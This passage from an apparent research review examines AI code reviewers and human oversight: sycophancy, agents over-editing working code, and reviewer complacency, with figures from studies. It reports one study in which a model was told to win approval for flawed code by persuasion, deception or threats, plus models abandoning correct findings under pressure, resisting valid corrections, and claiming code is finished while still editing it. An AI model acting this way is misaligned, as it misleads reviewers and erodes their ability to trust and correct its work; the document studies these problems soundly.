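Thinking-in-Bets can also make a model too resistant to correction. In another experiment, agents finished and tested their code, then received a complaint about one requirement, and a hidden test determined whether the complaint was valid. With the method, all four models broke less working code after invalid complaints. But together they made no edits after 42 of 95 valid complaints, compared with 25 of 98 for standard agents. Even so, three of the four models passed more tasks in the end with the method.

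The near-perfect result in the patch reviews probably has a similar drawback. Bui reports that with Thinking-in-Bets, balanced accuracy in these reviews was 0.77 for Flash-Lite but only 0.56 for Argon. If Argon resisted almost every mistaken complaint, a score of 0.56 means it changed its verdict after only about 11% of the valid ones. This may be less serious than it sounds, because under this method the model is supposed to answer a vague complaint by asking which case failed, and a person who had found a real bug could then describe it.

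Bui also tried a version that uses less compute by writing the record only when the model's confidence in its work is below 0.9. In sessions that mixed valid and mistaken complaints, Gemini 3.8 Flash fixed 17 of 23 real bugs with this version and 12 of 23 without it. Across all four Flash models, though, agents using this version fixed 18 of 39, compared with 25 of 45 for standard agents.

All of these experiments used Gemini models and simulated users. The mistaken complaints were mostly short and vague, but a real author may mix good and bad points in one message or give a detailed but wrong argument. The method could perform quite differently on such replies.

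### The missing test

In Bui's patch reviews, models withdrew a correct approval when a user criticised the code. Teams more often worry that a reviewer will withdraw a correct defect report when the code's author assures it the code is fine, as in the exchange about the mobile app. No published experiment seems to directly measure how often AI code reviewers do this with human authors.

One reason may be how researchers build their tests. Tufano (2026) points out in *Code Review is a Conversation* that most research treats review as a single step in which a tool reads a diff and writes comments. Researchers often remove longer discussions from their data, along with comments that didn't lead to a code change. Benchmarks then score the comments but not what happens after the code's author replies.

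Studies of sycophancy in code analysis often present the misleading claim before the verdict, as Liu and Gao did with their false assurances. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) also measures this framing effect, and reports that biased prompts changed up to 72% of verdicts about badly structured code.

In the closest test, *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), one AI model submitted code with a security flaw and another reviewed it against a written policy and test results. The researchers told the submitting model to win approval by persuasion, deception or threats, and each model could send up to four messages. Persuasion raised the approval rate more in code review than in similar tests with data-protection and research-methods reviewers. Across the three settings, persuasion raised approval by an average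 of about 18 percentage points, and deception by more than 30.

These figures probably overstate how often a reviewer abandons a finding under pressure. The persuasive author had more chances of approval because it could keep trying after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the reviewer's first decision. The author also began persuading in its first message, so some reviewers may have approved the code without ever objecting to it.

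*When AI reviews science* (2026) found a similar pattern in scientific peer review. An AI referee criticised research papers, then read a confident rebuttal containing no new evidence. The referee raised its score for 81% of the papers and lowered none. These results don't show whether the original criticisms were right, but the rebuttals gave the referee no new reason to raise its scores.

An AI reviewer can also identify a defect correctly and still accept the patch, even when nobody pressures it. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), Claude Haiku accepted 28 wrong patches at its high effort setting, and it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. A test of whether reassurance sways a reviewer should therefore record the final verdict as well as whether the reviewer still mentions the problem.

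Bui's 12.2% may not hold for defect reports. Huang and Zhang found that pressure pushed models towards answering "no" to yes-or-no questions, even though "no" could stand for either verdict. A reviewer asked "is this requirement met?" might therefore respond to pressure differently from one asked "is there a bug?" A defect report may also be easier to defend than an approval, because one failing input is enough to prove a bug, whereas showing that code is correct takes more than a single passing test.

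AI reviewers probably sometimes drop correct findings when a code author reassures them, but nobody knows how often. A team could measure this on its own tool by planting known bugs, waiting for the tool to report them, and replying with the same unsupported reassurance each time. It should also reply to some false alarms with true explanations, to check that the tool still withdraws findings that are wrong. Finally, it should rerun the review without any reply to see how often verdicts change by chance.

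### Editing sound code on request

An AI agent may also change good code when nobody says anything is wrong with it. Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Your Wish Is My Commit* using refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. They chose 50 short programs for standard algorithms and 10 larger pieces of highly graded coursework, all of which already worked and had little to improve. A simulated developer asked Claude Code or Codex to refactor each one ten times, without saying what to change or why.

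Across five models and 60 programs, there were 3,000 requests. The agents left the code unchanged after 454 of them (15%). Standard measures of complexity and maintainability improved mainly after the first request and then levelled off, but the agents kept editing. On the short programs, the average number of lines changed before an agent first stopped ranged from 8 to 31 times the length of the original program.

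An agent that left the code alone once could still change it when asked again. On the short programs, Claude Opus 4.8 first left the code alone after about three requests on average, sooner than any other model. When the requests continued, it changed almost seven times the original number of lines, more than any other model did after stopping.

Jiang and colleagues also report that agents often said code needed no more changes and edited it in the same turn. On the coursework, Opus did this in 72% of the turns in which it made such a statement. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers found the statements by searching for key phrases. An agent that made one last edit and then said the code was now in good shape could be counted as contradicting itself.

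The simulated developer was deliberately unreasonable, and agents are usually supposed to do what users ask. Complying with a pointless request is also different from giving up a true belief. The result still matters when an agent acts on review comments, because a vague request such as "clean this up" can produce a large new diff that someone has to review. In 275 of the 454 turns without an edit, the agent asked for a concrete goal, which suggests that reviewers should say what they want changed and what would count as finished.

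## What an AI review does to the person who reads after it

An AI reviewer's comments can sway the person who reads the change next. Suppose an AI reviewer reads the online shop's delivery fix and asks for a test of a basket worth exactly £50. The colleague who reviews it next agrees, and approves the change once the author has added the test. The AI's advice was sound, but it got him thinking about tests. Without it, he might have remembered that the mobile app has its own copy of the rule. That copy hasn't been fixed, so customers who use the app are still charged for delivery.

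### Complacency and automation bias

For decades, psychologists have studied automation complacency in people who monitor machines, such as pilots. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most definitions count lax checking as complacency only if it leads the person to miss failures.

Automation bias is a closely related tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of one's own judgement. It leads to omission errors, where people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as the colleague did with the mobile app. It also leads to commission errors, where people follow wrong advice, such as an AI reviewer's recommendation to change "50 or more" back to "greater than 50".

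People also miss things when no machine is helping them, so a classic experiment, *Automation*, compared performance on the same events with and without an automated decision aid. It found that having the aid, rather than general carelessness, caused the omission errors. But the aid also modestly improved performance on all the events where it worked properly.

An AI can mislead people in some cases and still make them much more accurate overall. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee MRI scans. AI help raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining errors to automation bias.

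Complacency seems to be worst when people are busy and the machine is usually right. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, concludes that complacency arises when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A developer who has both code to write and pull requests to review is in that position. In one experiment, people caught more of a system's failures when it failed more often, though still fewer than people who did the task by hand. Experience doesn't prevent complacency, which researchers have observed in experts as well as novices.

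This is awkward for teams, because a better AI reviewer gives people fewer reasons to check its work. A poor one can do harm too. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that people may do worse with an aid than without one when its reliability falls below about 70% to 75%. (An AI reviewer's recall isn't comparable with that figure, because recall leaves out false alarms.)

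A policy that the human approver is accountable for the code may do little to make that person read more carefully. BrainFacts also describes research on hiring in which reminding users that the final decision was theirs made no difference. Showing them separate ratings for several qualities, instead of one overall score, did reduce the bias.

### Twenty-nine developers and three kinds of review

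The most direct evidence on code review comes from Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They recruited 29 developers, with an average of 11 years of programming experience, to review small Java or Python programs, such as a tic-tac-toe game and a number converter. The researchers had planted one to seven problems in each program. Most were maintainability problems, such as duplicated code or comments that didn't match what the program did. Others were functional defects, including one that made the converter use base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

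The developers reviewed up to three programs each, under different conditions:

- **No AI review.** They started from scratch.
- **A ChatGPT review.** They started from comments by GPT-4, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to.
- **A planted review.** They started from a list of every problem the researchers had planted. The researchers wrote it, had ChatGPT reword it, and told the developers that an AI had generated it.

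The planted review stood in for a future AI that finds every planted problem and raises no false alarms. To compare the conditions fairly, the researchers selected 24 reviews from each, covering the same programs.

| Result | No AI review | ChatGPT review | Planted review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review they started from (mean) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues they kept from it (mean) | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
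| Issues in their final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems in their final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Different lines that all reviewers together commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time in minutes, mean (median) | 42 (37) | 56 (42) | 57 (50) |
| Confidence in the review, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

On average, the developers kept 89% of the issues the AI reported. (The means in the table give about 81% for ChatGPT's reviews, so the researchers probably averaged the shares from individual reviews.) This made their final reviews longer but not much more useful. Two developers from outside the study rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, other issues people found by themselves averaged 1.8, and other issues from ChatGPT averaged 1.6. For example, ChatGPT missed the hexadecimal bug, and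 in another case it suggested adding comments to code that was already fairly clear.

The unedited ChatGPT reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from these reviews reported a median of 50%, so they seem to have added very little of what ChatGPT had missed. Developers who started from scratch also reported a median of 50%.

One reason may be that they mostly looked at the lines ChatGPT had commented on. As a group, they commented on 371 different lines, against 484 for the developers without an AI review. On the Java version of the number converter, three people working from scratch reported eight issues on lines that only one of them mentioned. Three people who started from ChatGPT's review reported three such issues. A team that assigns two human reviewers to important changes might therefore get less from the second one if both read the same AI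 comments first.

The AI reviews didn't save developers time, even when the list of comments was short and entirely correct, because the developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Those given the planted review spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for those who wrote their own from scratch. The AI reviews may have slowed people down, but the differences in time weren't statistically significant, and the researchers discarded 13 of the 72 time measurements as faulty.

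The result on planted problems is also uncertain. Tufano and colleagues estimated that starting from ChatGPT's review had almost no effect on the odds of finding a planted problem, but their reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly half the odds to double. For someone who would otherwise find 50% of the problems, that means finding between 33% and 67%. The experiment provides no evidence that ChatGPT helped people find serious problems, but it was too small to rule out a considerable benefit or harm.

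### What a better model would change

Some of these results depend on what GPT-4 could do at the time. The researchers pasted in a program and asked for "a detailed code review", and the model found fewer than half of the planted problems while reporting many minor issues. Current AI reviewers can search the codebase, and their makers often tell them to report only important findings. The planted review gives some idea of how much these changes could help, since developers accepted its correct findings and their final reviews usually contained every planted problem.

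The planted review listed every planted problem, so it can't show what people do when a good AI reviewer misses something. Teams with today's best tools are somewhere between the two conditions, because their AI finds most bugs but they need people to find the rest.

Developers given the planted review commented on fewer different lines than those without an AI review. AI reviews will probably still affect where readers look when newer models replace GPT-4, because the effect depends more on the reader than on the model. Two earlier experiments that Tufano and colleagues describe found similar effects with no AI involved. Spadini and colleagues showed 85 people code that already had review comments, and the comments helped them find particular types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. Fregnan and colleagues changed the order of the files in a review with 106 participants, who were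 more likely to find bugs in the files they saw first.

The time result might change with experience. The developers had not used the AI reviewer before and couldn't know how far to trust it. After months with a reliable tool, they might check its comments faster, but the research on complacency suggests they would also become more likely to miss its mistakes.

No published trial seems to have repeated this design with current models. Yang and colleagues still cited the 29-developer experiment in October 2026 when they warned against trusting AI reviews too much. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, from the same month, calls for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue in people who review AI-written changes. A useful repeat would use an AI review that finds most of the planted defects, and measure how many of the remaining defects people find with and without it.

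Meta ran a much larger trial of a related feature, in which an AI writes a patch in response to a human reviewer's comment. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that Meta randomly assigned engineers to have the feature or not for five weeks in late 2024. With the patches visible to reviewers, changes spent 5.5% longer in review, and reviewers spent significantly more time looking at them. The patches were meant to help the code's author, but reviewers felt responsible for checking them, so these reviewers don't seem to have been complacent. Meta withdrew the feature, then tried a version that collapsed the patches for reviewers, which caused no significant slowdown.

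### When people distrust the AI

People sometimes examine AI-written code more closely than other code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. Humans wrote all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and included the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each passage was labelled for only some participants, so differences in the code can't explain the results.

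Participants looked longer at passages with the AI label, up to 60% longer for more complex code. Their eyes jumped about the same distance between points, which the researchers take as a sign that they were reading no more thoroughly. Participants may have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with the prompt, which 14 of the 32 said they used in their review. The study didn't measure how many faults people found, so it's unclear whether the extra time improved their reviews.

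*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) found a bias against AI, at least among students. The study analysed responses from 79 master's students and 14 professionals. Each participant considered four real security flaws and chose the better of two patches for each. The researchers then said that a human had written one patch and an AI the other, and let the participant choose again. In fact, AI models had written both patches, and both worked.

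Participants abandoned their first choice in 17% of cases when they heard that an AI had written it, and in 6% when they heard that a human had. The whole difference came from the students. The 14 professionals switched in two of 28 cases either way, but they are too few to show that professionals in general don't have this bias.

Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have taken passing tests as enough evidence that the patches were secure, which would be another way of relying on automation. All the participants knew that the patches had passed the relevant tests. The professionals mentioned security in 27% of their explanations for their first choice, compared with 49% for the students, and paid more attention to whether the code was easy to understand.

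Both experiments tested how people react to an AI author, whereas the 29-developer experiment tested how they react to an AI reviewer. People may well be suspicious of code that an AI wrote and still relax when an AI has checked it. If so, labeling AI-written code won't necessarily protect a team from complacency about AI reviews.

### What developers say about AI reviews

Magnússon and Aðalsteinsson (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, tried two versions of an AI assistant with ten employees of WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. One version opened with a summary of the pull request and a list of problems. The other waited for the reviewer to ask it questions. Six people preferred the AI-led version, two preferred asking questions, and two said it depended on the situation.

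People liked the AI-led version best for large pull requests and unfamiliar code. Some thought it would be most useful to newcomers, or to colleagues who usually skim a change and approve it. These reviewers would also find it hardest to notice what the AI had missed. Several people who knew the code well, or were thinking of riskier changes, preferred to lead the review themselves and ask their own questions.

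One participant said that with the AI's suggested improvements to concentrate on, "maybe I could miss something else." Another worried that after too many false alarms, people would stop reading the AI's comments and miss the real issues. A third guessed that the team, which now missed ten issues, might miss two with such a tool. The study relied on interviews and observations and included no count of defects, so it can't show which of them was right.

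The way an AI phrases its comments also seems to affect whether people accept them. For *Engagement in Code Review*, Alami, Cassee and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 software engineers about reviews of their own code by two or three peers and by ChatGPT. The engineers found the AI's feedback less emotionally taxing because it was always polite, but its comments took more mental effort because they were long and sometimes missed the context. In a second round with 15 of the engineers, the researchers adjusted the AI's instructions to suit their preferences. The engineers said comments took less effort to process when they were concise, clearly structured and easy to act on, and they seemed more willing to adopt such comments.

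These engineers were receiving feedback on their own code, so the results may not apply to a second reviewer. But a wrong comment can also be polite and concise, so making an AI reviewer's comments more pleasant to read could increase commission errors unless the comments also become more accurate.

### How much complacency would cancel the benefit

A calculation shows how careless people can become before an AI reviewer leaves a team worse off. Let *a* be the share of defects the AI catches, and *h* the share a person would catch alone. Let *k* be the share of the AI's misses that the same person catches when reading after it.

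The AI misses a share 1 − *a* of all defects, and the person then misses a share 1 − *k* of those. So the share that escapes both is (1 − *a*)(1 − *k*). A person working alone lets 1 − *h* escape. The pair does better if (1 − *a*)(1 − *k*) is smaller than 1 − *h*, which means

*k* > 1 − (1 − *h*)/(1 − *a*).

Suppose there are 100 defects and a person alone would catch 60, leaving 40. If the AI catches half, 50 remain, and the person has to catch more than 10 of them (20%) to leave fewer than 40. If the AI catches only a third, about 67 remain, and the person has to catch more than 27 of them (40%).

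| AI alone catches | Person must catch this share of the AI's misses to break even | Pair's total if the person catches 60% of the AI's misses |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 40% | 73% |
| One half | 20% | 80% |
| 60% or more | 0% | 84% or more |

An invented example shows why complacency is most dangerous with a mediocre AI reviewer. If a person working alone catches 60% of defects and the AI catches half, the person's rate can fall to 20% before the pair catches fewer defects than the person would alone. If the AI catches a third, the person's rate can fall only to 40%. Once the AI catches at least as many defects as the person would alone, the pair can't do worse than the person, though a careless reader will still miss many defects that a second reviewer could catch.

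In the 29-developer experiment, ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems, and the final reviews contained 50%. The developers therefore caught about 8 of every 58 problems that ChatGPT missed, so *k* was roughly 14%. That is almost exactly the break-even point, since developers without an AI review also found 50%. The estimate is rough because 42% is a mean and 50% is a median.

If the developers had caught half of ChatGPT's misses, the total would have been 71%. Complacency and the pull on attention probably don't explain the whole gap between 50% and 71%, because problems that an AI misses may also be harder for people to find. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that they are. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs in their benchmark, by design, but the results imply that those reviewers had caught only about 36% of the bugs that Claude Opus 5 missed. The reviewers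 hadn't seen Opus 5's reviews, so complacency about them can't explain the lower rate.

The formula also assumes that someone fixes every real defect the AI reports. Suppose the AI catches 50 of 100 defects, but developers act on only 80% of its correct findings. The AI then contributes 40 fixes instead of 50. To make up the difference, the person has to catch 20 of the 50 defects the AI missed instead of 10, so the break-even value of *k* doubles from 20% to 40%.

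Treating all defects as equally important can also hide a loss. Suppose an AI catches half of all defects but only a fifth of the serious ones, and a person working alone would catch 60% of the serious ones. For the two together to match that 60%, the person must still catch half of the serious defects the AI missed. This could have been a problem with the ChatGPT of 2024, which mostly added minor issues. It should be less of a problem with current agents, which were better at finding severe bugs than minor ones in Yang and colleagues' test. The formula also leaves out the time people spend on false alarms, which they could have spent looking for bugs.

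### Reading the code before the AI's comments

Tufano and colleagues recommend that people review the code themselves first and use the AI's review as a further check. Some developers at WirelessCar had the same idea. One wanted the assistant to tell the reviewer, "Do it yourself this time", and afterwards compare its report with the reviewer's. Bui's method uses a similar order for AI agents, having them write down what they believe before they read a user's criticism.

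Reading the code first stops the AI's comments from steering the reviewer, but a reviewer who knows that an AI will check the code afterwards may still read it less carefully. None of these experiments tested this order. Reviewers who read first also lose the quick orientation that people at WirelessCar valued in large pull requests. Tufano and colleagues expect this order to catch more problems without saving time.

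A team could keep some of that orientation by showing the AI's summary of the change first and hiding its list of problems until the reviewer has submitted their own comments. Meta's second trial suggests that hiding AI output by default is practical in a large company. Many AI reviewers post their comments before a colleague has opened the pull request, so the tool would have to enforce this order rather than rely on each reviewer not to look.

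## Whether reviewers skim more in practice

In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers who started from an AI review commented on fewer lines of code. Researchers can't watch people read code at thousands of companies, so they look for signs of skimming in records from sites such as GitHub. By some measures, people now write less about the code they review, but no study so far has shown whether AI reviewers are the reason.

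### Signs of skimming and other explanations for them

Reviewers who skim probably make more silent approvals, meaning approvals without any comment. But a colleague who silently approves the online shop's delivery fix may have glanced at it for five seconds, checked every copy of the rule and found nothing wrong, or raised his concerns with the author in person.

Skimming should also reduce the number of comments per line, but longer changes reduce it too. Three comments on 1,000 lines is half the rate of three comments on 500 lines, even if the extra 500 lines are a tool-generated file that nobody needs to read.

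Quick approval of a large change suggests skimming, since nobody can read 2,000 lines in two minutes. However, GitHub records when the author opened the pull request and when the review arrived, not when the reviewer began reading, so a review that arrives after ten hours may have taken only two minutes.

Even review counts can be misleading, because many reviewers are now AI agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents on GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review, and AI agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the rest. Of the comments by people, 28% were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error.

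The same study also compared agent-written and human-written changes within the same projects. Its counts imply that a person took part in reviewing 30% of the agent-written changes and 31% of the human-written ones. Instructions to agents and other automated tools made up 34% of the human comments on agent-written changes, compared with 6% on human-written changes. The remaining comments still include remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me").

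### How 400 reviewers changed with experience

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people become less careful as they review more AI-written code. The study followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on public GitHub projects, mostly in the first seven months of 2025. Together these people submitted 11,429 reviews.

The researchers compared each person's later reviews with their own earlier ones, so a change in who was reviewing could not explain any rise in the approval rate. If they had compared all reviews from January with all reviews from July, the rate could have risen because strict reviewers had left and lenient ones had joined, without anyone changing their behaviour.

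| Measure | Earlier reviews | Later reviews | Reviews compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% | First and second halves |
| Share that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last tenths |
| Share that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenths |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenths |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 | First and last tenths |
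| Median time from opening to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | First and second halves |

The study's headline figure is a 14.5-percentage-point rise between the first and last tenths. The 6.7-point rise between halves better reflects how a typical reviewer changed, because it uses all the reviews and the researchers tested it person by person. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change.

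Yu and colleagues checked several other explanations. The agents' changes didn't get shorter over the period, so later ones weren't obviously easier to review. The reviewers didn't become more lenient in general, either. In the same projects, approval of human-written changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agent-written changes rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. This comparison is weaker than the main one because it uses monthly averages for the whole group. Only 26 reviewers had enough reviews for the researchers to follow them individually.

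The agents may also have improved, which would make approving more of their work reasonable. All four main agents in the study received updates in 2025, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. They found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval much better than the date did. But reviewers gain experience over time, and half of them had submitted 17 reviews or fewer, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate.

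The researchers' main argument for habituation is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). They reason that reviewers whose trust had grown for good reason would approve more but inspect the code just as closely. However, approvals naturally contain fewer comments than requests for corrections, so some of this correlation would appear even if reviewers read as carefully as before.

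The approval rate is also a share of reviews, and one change can receive several. Suppose an agent's change gets two reviews with comments and then an approval, so the approval rate is one in three. If a better agent needs only one round of corrections, the rate rises to one in two and there are fewer comments, even if the reviewer still reads every line.

Some of the rise may correct earlier distrust. Reviewers approved fewer agent-written than human-written changes in January, and most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reported lower initial trust in AI-written changes.

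Yu and colleagues think the delays were longer because the pull requests spent more time waiting in a queue, so people probably weren't reading more carefully. If the queue was longer, these reviewers also had more work, which could itself explain why they wrote less.

### More agent-written changes now get a human review

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) appears to show human review of agent-written code increasing. The paper uses the full histories of 2,860 public projects that contained both agent-written and human-written changes. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that merged had no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for human-written changes. The median time to merge an agent-written change also rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours.

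Both trends could be real, because Yu and colleagues measured how people review a change, while Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anyone reviews it. A project could start reviewing all its agents' work while its reviewers read each change less carefully.

Projects also seem to choose which changes to review. Among projects that merged some changes without review, 69% of agent-written changes to tests went unreviewed, but only 25% of bug fixes did. Skipping a test file to spend more time on a bug fix may be sensible.

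Agarwal and colleagues point out that the trend in independent review depends on who counts as the author. In about 40% of a project's agent-written changes, on average, the only person in the discussion was the one who had started the agent. Independent review is more common for agent-written changes than for human-written ones if the agent counts as the author and that person as an independent reviewer, but much less common if the agent is just a tool and that person is reviewing their own work.

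Another analysis, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, covered 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. That is some evidence against skimming, although the AI-written code may have needed more corrections.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at an unnamed software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests each of them merged per month. The company roughly reached the target ten months later, when about 90% of its pull requests were labelled as AI-written.

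The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviews with at least one written comment fell from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%. Silent approvals stayed at around half.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so these percentages don't necessarily mean that people did less reviewing. The table converts the percentages into approximate counts, assuming they cover about the same period as the growth in pull requests.

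| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved silently | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the total number of pull requests grew much faster. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Reviewers may have had time for only a fixed number of careful reviews and approved the rest with little scrutiny, or the extra changes may have been routine and given them nothing to say.

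The fall in human review was also partly deliberate. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so the lack of human review on those changes isn't a sign of careless reviewers.

Some of the results are evidence against skimming. After June 2025, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They were also just as likely to have a human review, and took about 20% longer from the first human review to merge. Human reviewers at this company therefore don't seem to have been more lenient towards AI-written code. But the comparison can't detect a decline in scrutiny that affected all pull requests equally.

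There was no obvious damage to the product either. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Authors were no more likely than usual to submit a bug fix within one or two weeks of merging an AI-written change, once the researchers accounted for each author's overall activity. These measures would miss service outages, defects nobody had noticed yet, and code that was becoming harder to maintain.

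### Comments per line at 224 organisations

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that independent examiners question AI developers about their code, without AI help, to check that somebody understands it. To support the idea, they analysed reviews in 2,135 open-source repositories belonging to 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026.

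The table leaves out 42 accounts that submitted very large numbers of pull requests. "No AI detected" means the change carried no trace of an AI tool. The detection methods miss many uses of AI, so this group includes some AI-written code.

| Measure | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes with a human review, all changes counted equally | 77–78% | 79% | 71% |
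| The same, with repositories weighted by number of active contributors | 70–74% | 78% | 78% |
| The same, only the 332 repositories active throughout | 77–78% | 82% | 75% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines, all repositories | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines, only the 332 repositories | 4.04 | 2.11 | 1.45 |

Whether AI-written changes get less review depends on how repositories are weighted. The gap of about eight points in June disappears when repositories with more contributors count for more, so it seems to come mainly from repositories that merge many changes but have relatively few contributors.

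Among the 332 repositories that were active in every period, the comment rate fell by 48% for changes with no AI detected, compared with 54% in the full set. New projects with lax review entering the data after 2024 are therefore unlikely to explain most of the fall.

The choice of repositories matters much more for the 42 high-volume accounts. People reviewed about half of these accounts' merged changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. Among the 332 continuously active repositories, the June 2026 share was 44%, so most of the apparent drop happened in other repositories. Bodkin and colleagues identified these accounts by volume alone and don't know how much AI the accounts used.

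Longer changes explain much of the fall in comments per line. The paper's monthly totals imply that the average reviewed change with no AI detected grew from 366 lines in early 2024 to 603 in June 2026, while comments per change fell by about a quarter, from 1.45 to 1.10. If comments per change had stayed the same, the rate would still have fallen from 3.96 to 2.40 per 1,000 lines. On a proportional scale, the extra length accounts for nearly two-thirds of the decline.

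By the same calculation, the average change with detected AI use had 772 lines in June 2026 and received 1.11 comments, almost exactly the same number as other changes. These totals include generated files as well as code that someone needs to read, so they can't show whether reviewers missed anything important in the extra lines.

### Three causes mixed together

A fall in comments could have at least three causes: reviewers have more code to read, they have grown used to AI-written code, or they are relying on an AI reviewer. Only the last is the automation complacency described in the previous section. The cause matters because hiding the AI's comments until people finish their own review won't help a reviewer who has twice as many changes to read.

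Agarwal and colleagues treat workload and polished-looking code as separate influences on reviewers, in a theory they built from 3,100 articles and forum threads by practitioners. In their account, a heavier workload reduces both attention and motivation. Code that looks polished makes reviewers less suspicious, although scepticism about AI can counteract this. The researchers organised these practitioners' beliefs but didn't test them.

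The three causes should still leave different patterns:

- **More code to read.** People should review human-written code less thoroughly too, and they should become more careful again if their workload falls.
- **Familiarity with AI-written code.** The decline should appear mainly on AI-written changes, even in projects without an AI reviewer.
- **Relying on an AI reviewer.** People should be less thorough whenever an AI has reviewed the change, whoever wrote it and even if their workload stays the same.

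None of the studies keeps the three apart.

| Study | More code to read | Familiarity with AI-written code | AI reviewer present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Probably, since delays grew | Yes, measured by each person's number of reviews | Not recorded |
| He and colleagues | Yes, about twice as many pull requests per reviewer | Probably, since AI-written changes became the norm | Yes, but introduced for almost everyone at once |
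| Bodkin and colleagues | Yes, the median regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code | Probably | Not compared |

In Yu and colleagues' study, approval rose for agent-written changes and fell for human-written ones. Familiarity fits this pattern best, but better agents would also produce it. At the company He and colleagues studied, reviewers wrote the same number of careful reviews but twice as many silent approvals, which workload alone could explain. The AI reviewer may have made them more comfortable approving the rest, but nearly everyone got it at about the same time, so there was no similar group without it for comparison.

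### What happened when maintainers adopted an AI reviewer

*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of an AI reviewer. It covers 689 maintainers of open-source projects, mostly written in Python, who began using GitHub's Copilot reviewer after its launch in February 2025, and 1,902 maintainers who never used it. The researchers compared how each group's behaviour changed over the same months, so a trend that affected everyone should cancel out.

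The number of review comments per pull request rose by about 14% after adoption, which seems to contradict the idea that people comment less when an AI is also checking. But the paper doesn't say whether it counted only human comments. If it included Copilot's, the total could have risen while people wrote less.

The maintainers also chose when to adopt the tool, and some may have done so because they were getting busier. Afterwards they reviewed about 10% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, so adopting it may have added to their workload. If they did read less carefully, both explanations could be true.

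One further result is weak evidence against skimming. Average-sized changes merged faster when Copilot had reviewed them, but this advantage shrank as changes got larger. If people were using Copilot's review as an excuse not to read long changes, we would expect the advantage to grow. However, the advantage may have shrunk because Copilot raises more problems on long changes, and fixing them takes time.

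### Did the AI raise the small points first?

People might also comment less because the AI reviewer has already posted the comments they would have made. If it has flagged an unclear variable name, nobody needs to point it out again. A person could then read every line, agree with the AI's comments and approve the change without writing anything.

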